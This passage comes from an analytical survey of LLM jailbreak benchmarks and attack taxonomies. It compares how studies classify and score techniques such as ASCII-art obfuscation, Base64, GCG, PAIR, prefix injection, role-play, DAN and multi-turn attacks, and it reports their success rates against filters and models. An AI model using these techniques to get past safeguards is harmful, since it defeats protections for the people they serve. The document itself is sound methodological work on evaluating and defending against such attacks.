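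JailBound has no separate named attacks within its types, so its results can't show whether different attacks of one type behave alike. Even if the attacks did behave alike, the reason might be that one generator wrote them all from one definition. A fairer test would use the scores for generated persuasion prompts to predict the success of persuasion attacks that other people wrote.

### Classes for testing detectors

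*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured how often filters flag each attack technique, because a filter has to recognise an attack whether or not it would have worked. It evaluated 33 systems, including specialised classifiers and general models, such as GPT-5.4, instructed to act as filters.

They sorted 13 jailbreak techniques into three categories. Language and symbol obfuscation covers six techniques, including codes, rare languages and ASCII art (pictures of words made from typed characters). Cognitive and psychological hacking covers five, such as role-play and appeals to authority. Semantic and structural manipulation covers two, both of which place the harmful request among harmless ones.

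ASCII art was the hardest technique to detect. The median filter caught 11.6% of these prompts, and 17 of 19 filters caught fewer than half. An average for the obfuscation category could hide this. If a filter caught 90% of the prompts for each of the other five techniques and 10% of the ASCII art prompts, its average across the six would be about 77%.

The test set has more prompts for some techniques than for others. Each harmful or harmless base request appears once for every obfuscation and manipulation technique, but only once for the five psychological techniques combined, because a model has to write a new scenario each time. Role-play therefore gets about a fifth as many prompts as ASCII art. Waibl and colleagues also leave out attacks such as PAIR that adapt to a particular target, since results on those prompts would reflect the target as much as the filter.

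### The same attack under different labels

The four benchmarks would file some well-known attacks quite differently. Where a benchmark doesn't name an attack, the table goes by its definitions:

| Attack | JailbreakRadar | Security Cube | JailBound | BELLS-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play template | Human-based | Strategy-based | Scenario nesting | Psychological hacking |
| Base64 | Obfuscation-based | Flaw-based | Obfuscation and encryption | Obfuscation |
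| GCG | Feedback-based | Logprob-based | No obvious place | Obfuscation, as an added string |
| PAIR | Feedback-based | LLM-based | Depends on the text it writes | Left out |
| DrAttack | Obfuscation-based | Strategy-based | Input fragmentation | No obvious place |

The classifications come closest to agreeing on Base64, where a reader can see what the attacker did. They differ most on attacks that involve a search, because some are based on the search and others on the text it produces.

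These choices change the scores. In JailbreakRadar, DrAttack raises the average for obfuscation from 25% to 34%. In Security Cube, it lowers the average for strategy-based attacks from 57% to 49%. Someone comparing "obfuscation" scores across benchmarks could mistake a difference in how attacks are classified for a difference in the models.

Agreeing on labels wouldn't be enough, though. JailbreakRadar and Security Cube share four attacks and three models, and the table gives JailbreakRadar's success rate first in each cell:

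| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, also called LLM-Adaptive | 100% / 95% | 88% / 97% | 100% / 99% |
| GPTFuzzer | 85% / 92.5% | 31% / 23% | 79% / 88.5% |
| PAIR | 62% / 67.5% | 46% / 37% | 92% / 54% |
| DrAttack | 80% / 26.5% | 35% / 15.5% | 74% / 49.5% |

The two benchmarks' rates for LAA and GPTFuzzer, which both search for effective prompts, agree within 10 points. Their rates for DrAttack differ by more than 32 points on average, more than the typical difference between two attacks from different classes in either benchmark. The questions, judges and attack settings all differ, so the two sets of DrAttack results don't come from the same test. Publishing results for each attack and model, along with the attack settings, would at least let readers regroup the scores and find such discrepancies.

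### Alarming words and familiar wrappers

Surface patterns in a benchmark's prompts can make its results misleading even before anyone applies an attack. Chu and colleagues report that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, contains 24 requests about bombs. A model that refuses any prompt containing certain words could do very well on such a set.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) tested this by removing the alarming wording from AdvBench requests while keeping their intent. The success rate rose from 5.38% to 86.79%. The low original rate therefore poorly predicted how the models would respond to the same requests in calmer language. This conclusion holds only if the rewritten requests ask for equally harmful help, because requests for less harmful help would raise the success rate without exposing a weakness.

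Here a form of rewording added 81 points, whereas the two Perturbation categories in the MLCommons benchmark, which include rewording, scored only a few points above the baseline. The models and requests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a tester who had tried only weak rewordings would have had little reason to expect a strong one. The effect may depend mainly on whether the rewording removes the words that trigger a refusal, and classifying an attack as "rewording" doesn't show whether it does.

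Chu and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. LAA was their strongest attack overall, but on Llama 3.1 it did worse than translating the prompt into Zulu when the request was for terrorist content. They suggest that the model may have strong safeguards against particular English phrases that remain in the prompt under LAA but not after translation.

Filters can also make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless request because of its format. When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak formats, the median specialised filter flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The two detectors that caught ASCII-art jailbreaks also flagged most harmless ASCII art.

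A benchmark that contains only harmful prompts would reward Lakera Guard for this behaviour.

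## Attacks made by people and labelled by technique

In the benchmarks so far, the testers chose the attacks and usually knew each attack's class before running it. Some researchers instead collect whatever attacks people try against a model and classify them afterwards. These collections show whether a set of classes fits what attackers do when they aren't told to stick to one technique.

### Two early collections

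*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. Each of the ten challenges gave the model a task, such as translating a sentence, and competitors had to make it output a fixed phrase or a hidden key instead. This is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, since the phrase was harmless, but the two share many techniques.

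The researchers listed techniques from published papers, merged duplicates and added new ones from the competition, for a total of 29. They recorded when one technique was a kind of another, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, and when one contained another as a part. A prompt could therefore have several labels, which the MLCommons one-leaf rule forbids.

Schulhoff and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 1,000 of the prompts. Nearly all contained a "simple" or "compound" instruction, so those two labels do little to distinguish the prompts. The next most common class is unclear, because they name one in the text and a different one in a figure caption.

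*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) uses ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, ran the prompts on a model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that got a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these themselves and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to label the known tactics in the whole set and define any new ones.

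GPT-4 marked 105,438 uses of tactics, an average of 6.26 per prompt. Software then merged tactics with similar definitions, leaving 5,688, such as putting a content warning before the harmful part and blaming the model for not complying. The count of 5,688 depends on how similar two definitions must be to be merged, and asking GPT-4 to look for new tactics may have inflated it. Still, a prompt that uses around six tactics is hard to assign to a single leaf of a taxonomy.

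The prompts came from two chat logs, one yielding 2,526 tactics and the other 3,903. The combined total is 5,688, so the logs seem to share only about 740. Either the two groups of users jailbreak quite differently, or the software splits what a person would call one tactic into several.

Neither collection is good evidence of which techniques work best. Every WildTeaming prompt had already succeeded against a weak model, so failed tactics are missing. HackAPrompt kept the failures, but its success rate was 7.7% on the practice page and 83.2% among official entries, presumably because competitors entered prompts they had already tested. A technique's apparent success would depend heavily on whether its prompts came from the practice page or the official entries.

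### Forty-eight students and an Italian model

*Guarding the Guardrails* first appeared in October 2025 and then in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026. It kept failed attacks as well as successful ones and labelled them all using a taxonomy based on mechanisms. The researchers, at Sapienza University of Rome, gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Most of the attacks were in Italian.

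The students worked on nine tasks. In six, they tried to make the model produce gender bias, ethnic bias, a privacy violation, physically harmful information, other harmful information or a false claim. In the other three, which resembled the library chatbot's rule about endings, they tried to make the model break an arbitrary restriction, reveal a secret word or reveal its hidden instructions.

This produced 1,364 conversations, with about three attacking prompts in each. The attacks succeeded in 185 of them, or 13.6%. The Sapienza team labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained. They report no measure of agreement between labellers.

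### Merging the earlier taxonomies

The taxonomy has 50 techniques in seven families. The team assembled it from published classifications and adjusted it after seeing the students' attacks:

| Family | What the attacker does | Names in earlier taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story, game or research project | Cognitive hacking, pretending, virtualisation |
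| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority, or claims that somebody has already removed the restrictions | Privilege escalation |
| Persuasion | Uses evidence, authority, emotion, urgency or threats | Thirteen persuasion strategies, condensed into six groups |
| Cognitive overload | Adds distractions, splits the request up or buries it in a long prompt | Attention shifting, payload splitting |
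| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the spelling, wording, alphabet, language or format | Orthographic techniques, mismatched generalisation |
| Goal conflict | Sets a second instruction against the safety rules | Competing objectives, goal hijacking |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually escalating requests | Many-shot jailbreaking, for one of its techniques |

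"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with training data, but here it refers only to what the attacker puts in the conversation.

The merged taxonomy mixes different kinds of explanation. Two of its seven families are the general causes proposed by Wei and colleagues, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Another is role-play, which NIST had already classed under competing objectives. So the separate labels "goal conflict" and "impersonation" don't mean that role-play attacks work for a different reason.

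The Sapienza taxonomy also explains one technique differently from HackAPrompt, the source it cites. ChatGPT often spoiled HackAPrompt entries by writing more text after the target phrase. One team found that it could pad the prompt with thousands of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, and leave ChatGPT no room for the extra text. The taxonomy cites HackAPrompt for a technique called context saturation, but explains that a model close to its length limit may behave unpredictably and fail to block harmful content. The prompts may look alike, but the taxonomy's explanation concerns the model's safeguards rather than the length of its answer.

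### Success by family

*Guarding the Guardrails* gives these results, to which the table adds each row's share of the 1,364 conversations:

| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 38 | 13.1% |
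| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Ready-made automatic attack* | 51 | 3.7% | 12 | 23.5% |
| *No technique* | 110 | 8.1% | 7 | 6.4% |

The order partly matches MLCommons' results, where role-play also did well and encoding badly. But the seven families' success rates span only eight points. My rough calculation, which ignores the overlap between families, suggests that if all seven had the same true success rate, chance would produce a spread this wide about a quarter of the time.

 

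Some techniques differ from the rest of their family by much more than that. Prefix injection, which dictates how the answer begins, belongs to the goal-conflict family. When students combined it with other techniques, it succeeded in 19 of about 61 conversations (31.1%), compared with about 10% for the rest of the family. Its success rate was the highest of 50 techniques, so it is probably partly due to luck, but a tester who knew only the family's average would have badly underestimated it.

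Attacks in the encoding family succeeded in 13 conversations, or 9.4%. The family includes "lexical techniques", short strings that trigger a failure, which succeeded in 12 of the 41 conversations where students used no other technique. Either the rest of the family succeeded only once in 98 conversations, or the team counted some of the 12 successes elsewhere, perhaps as automatic attacks, which also have 12 successes. In the first case, the 9.4% average is far below the rate for lexical techniques (29%) and far above the rate for the rest of the family (1%).

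Combinations make it even harder to tell which technique caused a success. Excluding the two rows in italics, conversations involve nearly two families each on average, and a success counts for every family involved. If a student tries flattery, then a story, then a dictated opening, and the last one works, the success also counts for flattery and the story. The most successful pair was prefix injection with objective juxtaposition, which puts a legitimate goal next to a harmful one. The pair worked in 6 of 20 conversations, no better than prefix injection did in combinations generally.

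The tasks weren't equally hard either. Students broke the arbitrary restriction 48% of the time, and the Sapienza team acknowledges that this skewed the results. Suppose the success rate on the other tasks averaged 10%. A technique with half its uses on the easy task would score 29%, and an equally good one with a tenth of its uses there would score 14%.

Skill has the same effect. Suppose one student gets past the library chatbot on 30% of her attempts and another on 10% of his, whatever technique they use. If she prefers codes and he prefers stories, codes will look three times as effective as stories. In the Sapienza data, the students who knew about prefix injection may have been those who had read about jailbreaks. This could also explain part of the gap between plain requests, at 6.4%, and everything else, at about 14%. Assigning techniques to students at random would remove the problem,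 but the data would no longer show which techniques people choose.

### Does the taxonomy help a detector?

The Sapienza team also tested whether GPT-5 recognised jailbreaks better with the taxonomy in its prompt. They used only successful attacks and dropped the three tasks about hidden instructions and restrictions, because malicious intent is a matter of opinion there. That left 91 conversations. GPT-5 read the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign":

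| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without it | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without it | 13 | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0% of the 91 conversations, with 13 newly detected and 2 no longer detected. If the conversations were independent, a split this uneven would be very unlikely to come from chance (p ≈ 0.007). They probably weren't fully independent, since students wrote several each and the team calls them "branches", but the improvement is probably real for this set.

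It is much less clear that the classes caused it. All 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. A long list of attack techniques could simply make GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak, and this can't be checked without harmless conversations. Harmless role-plays would have been an especially useful control, because the filters that Waibl and colleagues tested often flagged harmless requests in jailbreak formats.

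Missing one attack may be worse than blocking one harmless prompt, as the Sapienza team argues about their second experiment, but the tradeoff also depends on how common jailbreaks are. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are jailbreaks, raising detection by 12 percentage points catches 12 more of them, while raising the false alarm rate by one point flags 999 more harmless conversations.

Another possibility is that the taxonomy changed what GPT-5 counted as a jailbreak. The largest improvement, 29.4%, was on attempts to make the model state falsehoods, and it accounts for at least five of the net gain of eleven. A request for an article based on a false premise doesn't look much like a jailbreak, but the taxonomy has a category for false premises, so a detector using it should count such requests. A one-sentence definition of a jailbreak might have had the same effect.

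To isolate the effect of mechanism classes, the team would have needed to compare the taxonomy with other additions of similar length, such as a list of harms or the same 50 techniques in no particular order. The team had also refined the taxonomy using this same challenge, so the attacks weren't held out. Most of the conversations were in Italian, and the gain might be smaller in English, where GPT-5 may already perform better.

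In the second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in each conversation, with and without the taxonomy. With the taxonomy, recall (the share of the human labels that GPT-5 found) rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for the second level and from 0.17 to 0.23 for the third. Some of the gain may come from using the taxonomy's vocabulary, because the researchers had to match GPT-5's own terms to the nearest category when scoring the answers it gave without the taxonomy.

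Even 0.26 is low. About a third of the family labels across all 185 successful conversations were "impersonation", so if the 91 had a similar mix, a detector that always answered "impersonation" would have found about a third of the labels. GPT-5 evidently got better at noticing jailbreaks without becoming much good at classifying them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the classes themselves caused the improvement.

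### The African benchmark

The largest recent set of human-made attacks labelled by technique is the African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark. It came from a contest launched in March 2026 by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and Zindi, a data-science competition platform. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, the benchmark was released on 29 July.

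Zindi organiser meganomaly (2026) explains in *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!* how the organisers reduced 42,329 attacks to 4,216. They removed invalid entries and near-duplicates, had language models score the rest, and kept only attacks that worked again when re-run. The remaining attacks cover 39 techniques and 16 risk categories. Like the WildTeaming set, this one contains only successful attacks, so it can't show which techniques fail.

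Role-play is the most common label in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, at 12.9% of prompts, followed by indirect requests (10.4%), hypothetical scenarios (9.7%), context poisoning (8.0%), persona hijacking and adversarial rephrasing (7.0% each), and translation pivot (6.5%). The other 32 techniques account for the remaining 38.5%, an average of about 50 prompts each.

Participants labelled each of their own attacks with one attack type from a supplied list. The types describe different aspects of a request. Role-play and hypothetical scenarios describe its setting, rephrasing describes its wording, and translation pivot describes its language. A hypothetical scenario in which the model plays a doctor, translated from English into Hausa, could therefore fit at least three types (role-play, hypothetical scenario and translation pivot).

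*Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs* (Yehoshua, 2026), a participant's report on 15 attacks, also lists "prompt injection" and "direct jailbreak" as attack types. These terms are closer to names for the whole subject than for techniques. Yehoshua classifies translations of DAN, a famous template that gives the model an unrestricted persona, as direct jailbreaks, whereas the Sapienza team treats DAN as a combination of fictional framing and goal conflict.

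### Prizes and fashions

How often a technique appears in a contest depends partly on the rules. HackAPrompt scored a successful prompt of length |*p*| on a challenge of difficulty *d* as

$$s = m \cdot d \cdot (10^5 - |p|)$$

where *m* was 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other models. Padding a prompt with 3,000 tokens would cost about 3% of the score, while a win against ChatGPT doubled it. (The worked example in the paper uses 10,000 instead of 100,000, which would make the cost about 30%, still well worth paying.) Competitors therefore had good reason to use the padding trick. Somebody who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot doesn't care whether it adds a sentence at the end.

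The African contest based 20% of the final score on diversity, which rewarded participants for spreading their attacks over many techniques. The shares above are therefore probably more even than among ordinary users. In the comments on meganomaly's *Scoring Update* (2026), one participant complained that prompts with altered characters scored zero even though the model had failed. If that was common, the contest also discouraged that type of attack.

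The Sapienza students competed without such a formula, but half of their conversations used impersonation, the kind of jailbreak that people share most. A tester could reasonably use these proportions to predict which attacks students would try in two hours, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker would do.

### Do labellers agree?

The closest thing to an agreement figure in these projects comes from HackAPrompt, where GPT-4 matched the researchers' labels about 75% of the time. That figure compares a model with the people who wrote the classes, whereas the first test of a useful classification is whether people who had no part in writing the taxonomy agree with one another.

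Raw agreement can also flatter a taxonomy when some labels are very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

HackAPrompt's 75% agreement is hard to interpret without a breakdown by label, because two of its labels applied to nearly every prompt. Labellers can agree on such labels most of the time by chance. If two labellers each applied "compound instruction" to 95% of prompts at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time. If real labellers using the label that often agreed 92% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

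The African contest did check labels. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) warned participants that they could lose points for mislabelling an attack, and the judges scored classification accuracy. But this was one part of a 20-point rubric, so an attack with a doubtful label could still score well on the other parts. In *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (2026), meganomaly had promised that humans would do the final evaluation, but the pipeline the organisers described in May used Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 as judges, with Claude Sonnet to settle disagreements. If the organisers published these disagreements by technique, readers could see which labels are hard to tell apart even when the judges use the same definitions.

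## What testing class by class leaves out

Labellers can only use the labels on their list, and a benchmark only includes the attacks its designers thought of. A model could resist every attack in the benchmark and still fail against a new one, a combination of two familiar ones, or a request that somebody works up to over a long conversation.

### Where the 507 classes came from

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looks for attacks that benchmarks miss. It reports that six public benchmarks reach at most 25% coverage. That figure is not the share of the paper's 507 attack classes that the benchmarks test.

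The team took 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and listed the attacks that work on a deployed model, leaving out those that tamper with its training. It found 6,366 mentions, many of them the same attack under different names. GCG, which adds an optimised string to a request, had 29 names. After merging duplicates, the team had 2,521 attacks to sort into a tree with 507 leaves. Software matched about 5% of them by name, and Gemini classified the rest.

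The number of attacks per leaf varies widely. The team added 106 leaves for attacks that none of the papers mentioned, while 60 leaves hold ten or more attacks each. One of these, for altered images, holds 126.

To compare the tree with the benchmarks, the team put its leaves into a grid. The rows are what the attacker is after, and the columns are the defence that the attack gets around. In the version below, the numbers are leaves, and the words show where at least one benchmark has a test:

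| | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | 78, partly tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly tested | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Leaked information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The team read each benchmark's documentation, matched its attacks to leaves of the taxonomy where they could, and looked up the corresponding cell. They classified automated searches by the text each one produces, so GCG counts as obfuscation and PAIR as persuasion. This avoids the MLCommons problem of identical prompts falling into different categories.

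A cell counts as tested if a benchmark has at least five methods for it or a set of tests made for it, and as partly tested if a benchmark has one to four methods for it. The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or a quarter. HarmBench, a general jailbreak benchmark, accounts for the four in the top row, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test models that use tools, account for the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT don't add any cells.

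One of the six cells has no leaves, although the taxonomy was built from 932 papers. Iyer and colleagues describe this cell as a gap in the literature, but two of the audited benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, already test the attack that belongs in it, which uses instructions hidden in outside content to make a model leak information.

The benchmarks don't test any attacks in the bottom row or the right-hand column, some of which are serious. One makes a reasoning model use up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving the right answer, which could cost a chatbot's owner a lot of money. No jailbreak evaluator would flag this as a violation, because the answer is correct. Some attacks on model internals also need direct access to the model, which a chatbot's user doesn't have.

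By the audit's definitions, a benchmark of written prompts that aim at unsafe output can cover three of the 24 cells (12.5%). Most of the empty cells are therefore gaps in security testing as a whole and fall outside the scope of a jailbreak benchmark. MLCommons published results for seven of its own eight categories (88%).

### A quarter of what?

The percentage depends heavily on how the auditors divide the attacks. The table below uses the same benchmarks throughout and changes only the division. Apart from the 25%, and a rough version of the last figure, these calculations aren't in the paper:

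| Division | Tested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By defence only | 5 of 6 columns | 83% |
| By target only | 3 of 4 rows | 75% |
| By both | 6 of 24 cells | 25% |
| By both, with disrupted service split into its three kinds | 6 of 36 cells | 17% |
| By both, with unsafe output split into two hazards | 10 of 30 cells | 33% |
| By both, counting the leaves in each tested cell | 409 of 507 leaves | 81% |

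Iyer and colleagues state that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage covered. The fifth line is a counterexample if HarmBench tests both hazards with all four kinds of technique. Splitting a row or column raises the percentage if the benchmarks test it and lowers the percentage if they don't.

They are right that regrouping techniques won't produce a test of disrupted service, since none of the benchmarks has one. They also object, with good reason, that the 81% gives most weight to whatever researchers have written most about. A more serious problem is that the 81% counts every leaf in a cell as covered once a benchmark tests enough of them to qualify. HarmBench has 18 methods, and its four cells contain 364 leaves. Even if each method matched a different leaf, HarmBench would have tested only about 5% of them.

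The same benchmarks cover 81% of the leaves only if a test of one attack can represent neighbouring attacks. Otherwise, they cover far less. The earlier comparison of DrAttack with Base64 suggests that one attack often can't represent its neighbours. A coverage figure helps find classes with no tests, but it is weak evidence of how well the other classes have been tested.

The audit includes a measure of agreement between two people, which the red-teaming projects lacked. Two experts separately classified 115 attacks, choosing the same leaf for 70.4% (kappa 0.70) and the same cell for 86.1% (kappa 0.84). This agreement is good but probably inflated, because both experts were reviewing labels that Gemini had already suggested. One accepted 92% of the suggestions and the other 72%.

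Claude Opus 4.6 classified 200 of the attacks using the same instructions as Gemini and put 80.5% of them in the same cell as Gemini did. For 28 of the other 39, it chose the same target but a different technique, so the two models agreed more often on what the attacker wanted than on how the attack worked. This may be partly because about three quarters of the leaves share one target.

The team also did a small check using another team's survey, which cited 26 papers on attacks within the database's scope. The database lacked 18 of these papers, but the techniques in all 18 fit into the tree. That is encouraging, although most techniques would fit into a tree with large catch-all leaves.

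It has much less room for mixtures. Of the 316 leaves for jailbreaking, just one is for hybrid and composite attacks.

### Attacks made of several techniques

Almost all the attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard combine techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* lists 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and these can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The random attacks described earlier are a tiny sample of these combinations, and a single experienced red-teamer specified the expert-guided attacks.

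Its test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous whatever the stated purpose.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least four went on to a further 24, and those that worked on at least 12 of these went on to all 72. At that stage, the threshold for a universal jailbreak was 54 successes. The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain:

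| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals, like benchmark scores, depend on the mix of attacks. If FAR.AI had run 1,000 expert attacks and 500 random ones, Grok's total would have been about 800. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the 448 as "distinct", but many of them share techniques. FAR.AI discounts such near-duplicates when it estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak.

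FAR.AI also uses these attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found attack of these kinds reliably gets its model to give usable help with the five kinds of harm. FAR.AI reasons that other companies already block these attacks with publicly described methods, so a developer whose model fails has neglected a problem it could have fixed. FAR.AI does not claim that a model that passes is secure.

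That caution is sensible, because even after zero successes in 1,000 random attacks, up to about 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, could still work (at 95% confidence). FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it says can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, that the UK AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every frontier system it tested. Bypassing safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Gray Swan's tests similarly found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

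### An odd result in biology

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. The hazard seems to have mattered a great deal here, whereas in the MLCommons benchmark the attack category made more difference than the hazard.

One likely reason is a filter. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests with no attack, Gemini's provider blocked at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, but it blocked at most 2.8% of the requests in the other domains. Grok's provider blocked more than 80% of the biology requests. Anthropic blocked every request sent to Fable 5 without an attack in all five domains.

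The evaluator may be another reason, since it missed 33% of the biology jailbreaks that human labelers judged successful. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence that none exist in biology than in cyber, where the evaluator missed 11% of successful jailbreaks.

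Across all domains, it missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that actually succeeded about 98% of the time would have a measured success rate of 75%. FAR.AI acknowledges that it has probably undercounted jailbreaks. It argues that this doesn't change how the models compare, but the undercount could easily affect comparisons between domains.

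### Could single scores have predicted this?

Suppose the library chatbot reveals the ending to 10% of requests set in a story and 20% of requests in Morse code. If the two tricks succeed independently of each other, and combining them doesn't spoil either, a story in Morse code should work

$$1-(1-0.1)(1-0.2)=28\%$$

of the time. If the real figure were 70%, the single scores would have concealed most of the danger. If it were 5%, the tricks would be getting in each other's way, perhaps because the chatbot loses the thread.

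FAR.AI published success rates for requests with no attack, which were close to zero, and results for combinations of techniques, but no scores for techniques used alone. It tells developers that jailbreaks often become more effective when combined. This is probably true, and the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues also suggests it, but the leaderboard's figures can't show it.

What FAR.AI does report is each technique's "marginal lift", which is the success rate of the random attacks that include the technique minus the success rate of those that don't:

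$$\text{lift}(t)=\text{ASR}_{\text{with }t}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without }t}$$

Since the random attacks vary the techniques independently, this is a fair estimate of what a technique adds on average when others are present. That can differ greatly from its effect alone. An encoding that hides a request from a filter may achieve nothing if the model still refuses, but become useful once another technique has persuaded the model to answer. MLCommons' low score for encoding therefore doesn't show that encoding is harmless when combined with other techniques.

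Some evidence suggests that lift carries over to new combinations. The five techniques the red-teamer favoured most all had positive lift in the random attacks, while five the red-teamer avoided had little or none. The red-teamer chose from experience, so the random attacks were a partly independent check. FAR.AI also gives examples of techniques that helped on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, and others that helped in some cases and hurt in others. A single score for a technique with mixed results would mislead readers about where it helps.

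FAR.AI compared average success rates for Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. The ten combinations of model and domain ranked in nearly the same order under random attacks as under expert attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). A tester who had seen only the random results could have predicted where the expert attacks would work best without knowing which techniques they used, but would have badly underestimated how often they worked.

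To find out whether mechanism classes improve on that, someone would have to group the 67 techniques by class and predict the results of combinations they hadn't seen. FAR.AI probably has the data to do this, but outsiders can't because the public version hides the names of the techniques in its lift charts.

### Attacks over several turns

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI and elsewhere had people attack defended models over several turns of conversation. Their paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, reports success on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that had kept automated single-prompt attacks to single-digit success rates. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of human attackers from the effect of multiple turns.

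Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco. Each model answered 2,006 single prompts and then faced an average of 466 attacks in about 97 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to its replies. The table shows all eight models whose two rates differed by more than 15 points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
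|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking changes a good deal between single prompts and multi-turn conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite placed twelfth of the 15 models on single prompts but first in conversations. A buyer going by single-turn scores would have preferred Gemini 3 Pro to any of the Nova models, but the multi-turn scores favor the Nova models.

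Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn scores are a poor guide to what happens when attackers can adapt. They may well be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. They don't say that the two tests used the same requests, and the attack labels differ too. The Nova results, where success rates were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test, suggest that the tests differed in more than length. If an opening prompt would succeed alone, it should also succeed at the start of a conversation, so extra turns by themselves shouldn't lower the success rate. Something else must have lowered it, such as easier requests in the single-turn set, weaker opening prompts in the conversations, or a different way of counting.

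The multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and each conversation contained nearly five, so the margin of error depends on how closely the outcomes within a conversation are related. For GPT-5.4, it would be about four points if the attacks were independent and about nine if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. Even nine points is too small to explain the biggest changes, but it makes the order of the models with rates between 11% and 16% very uncertain.

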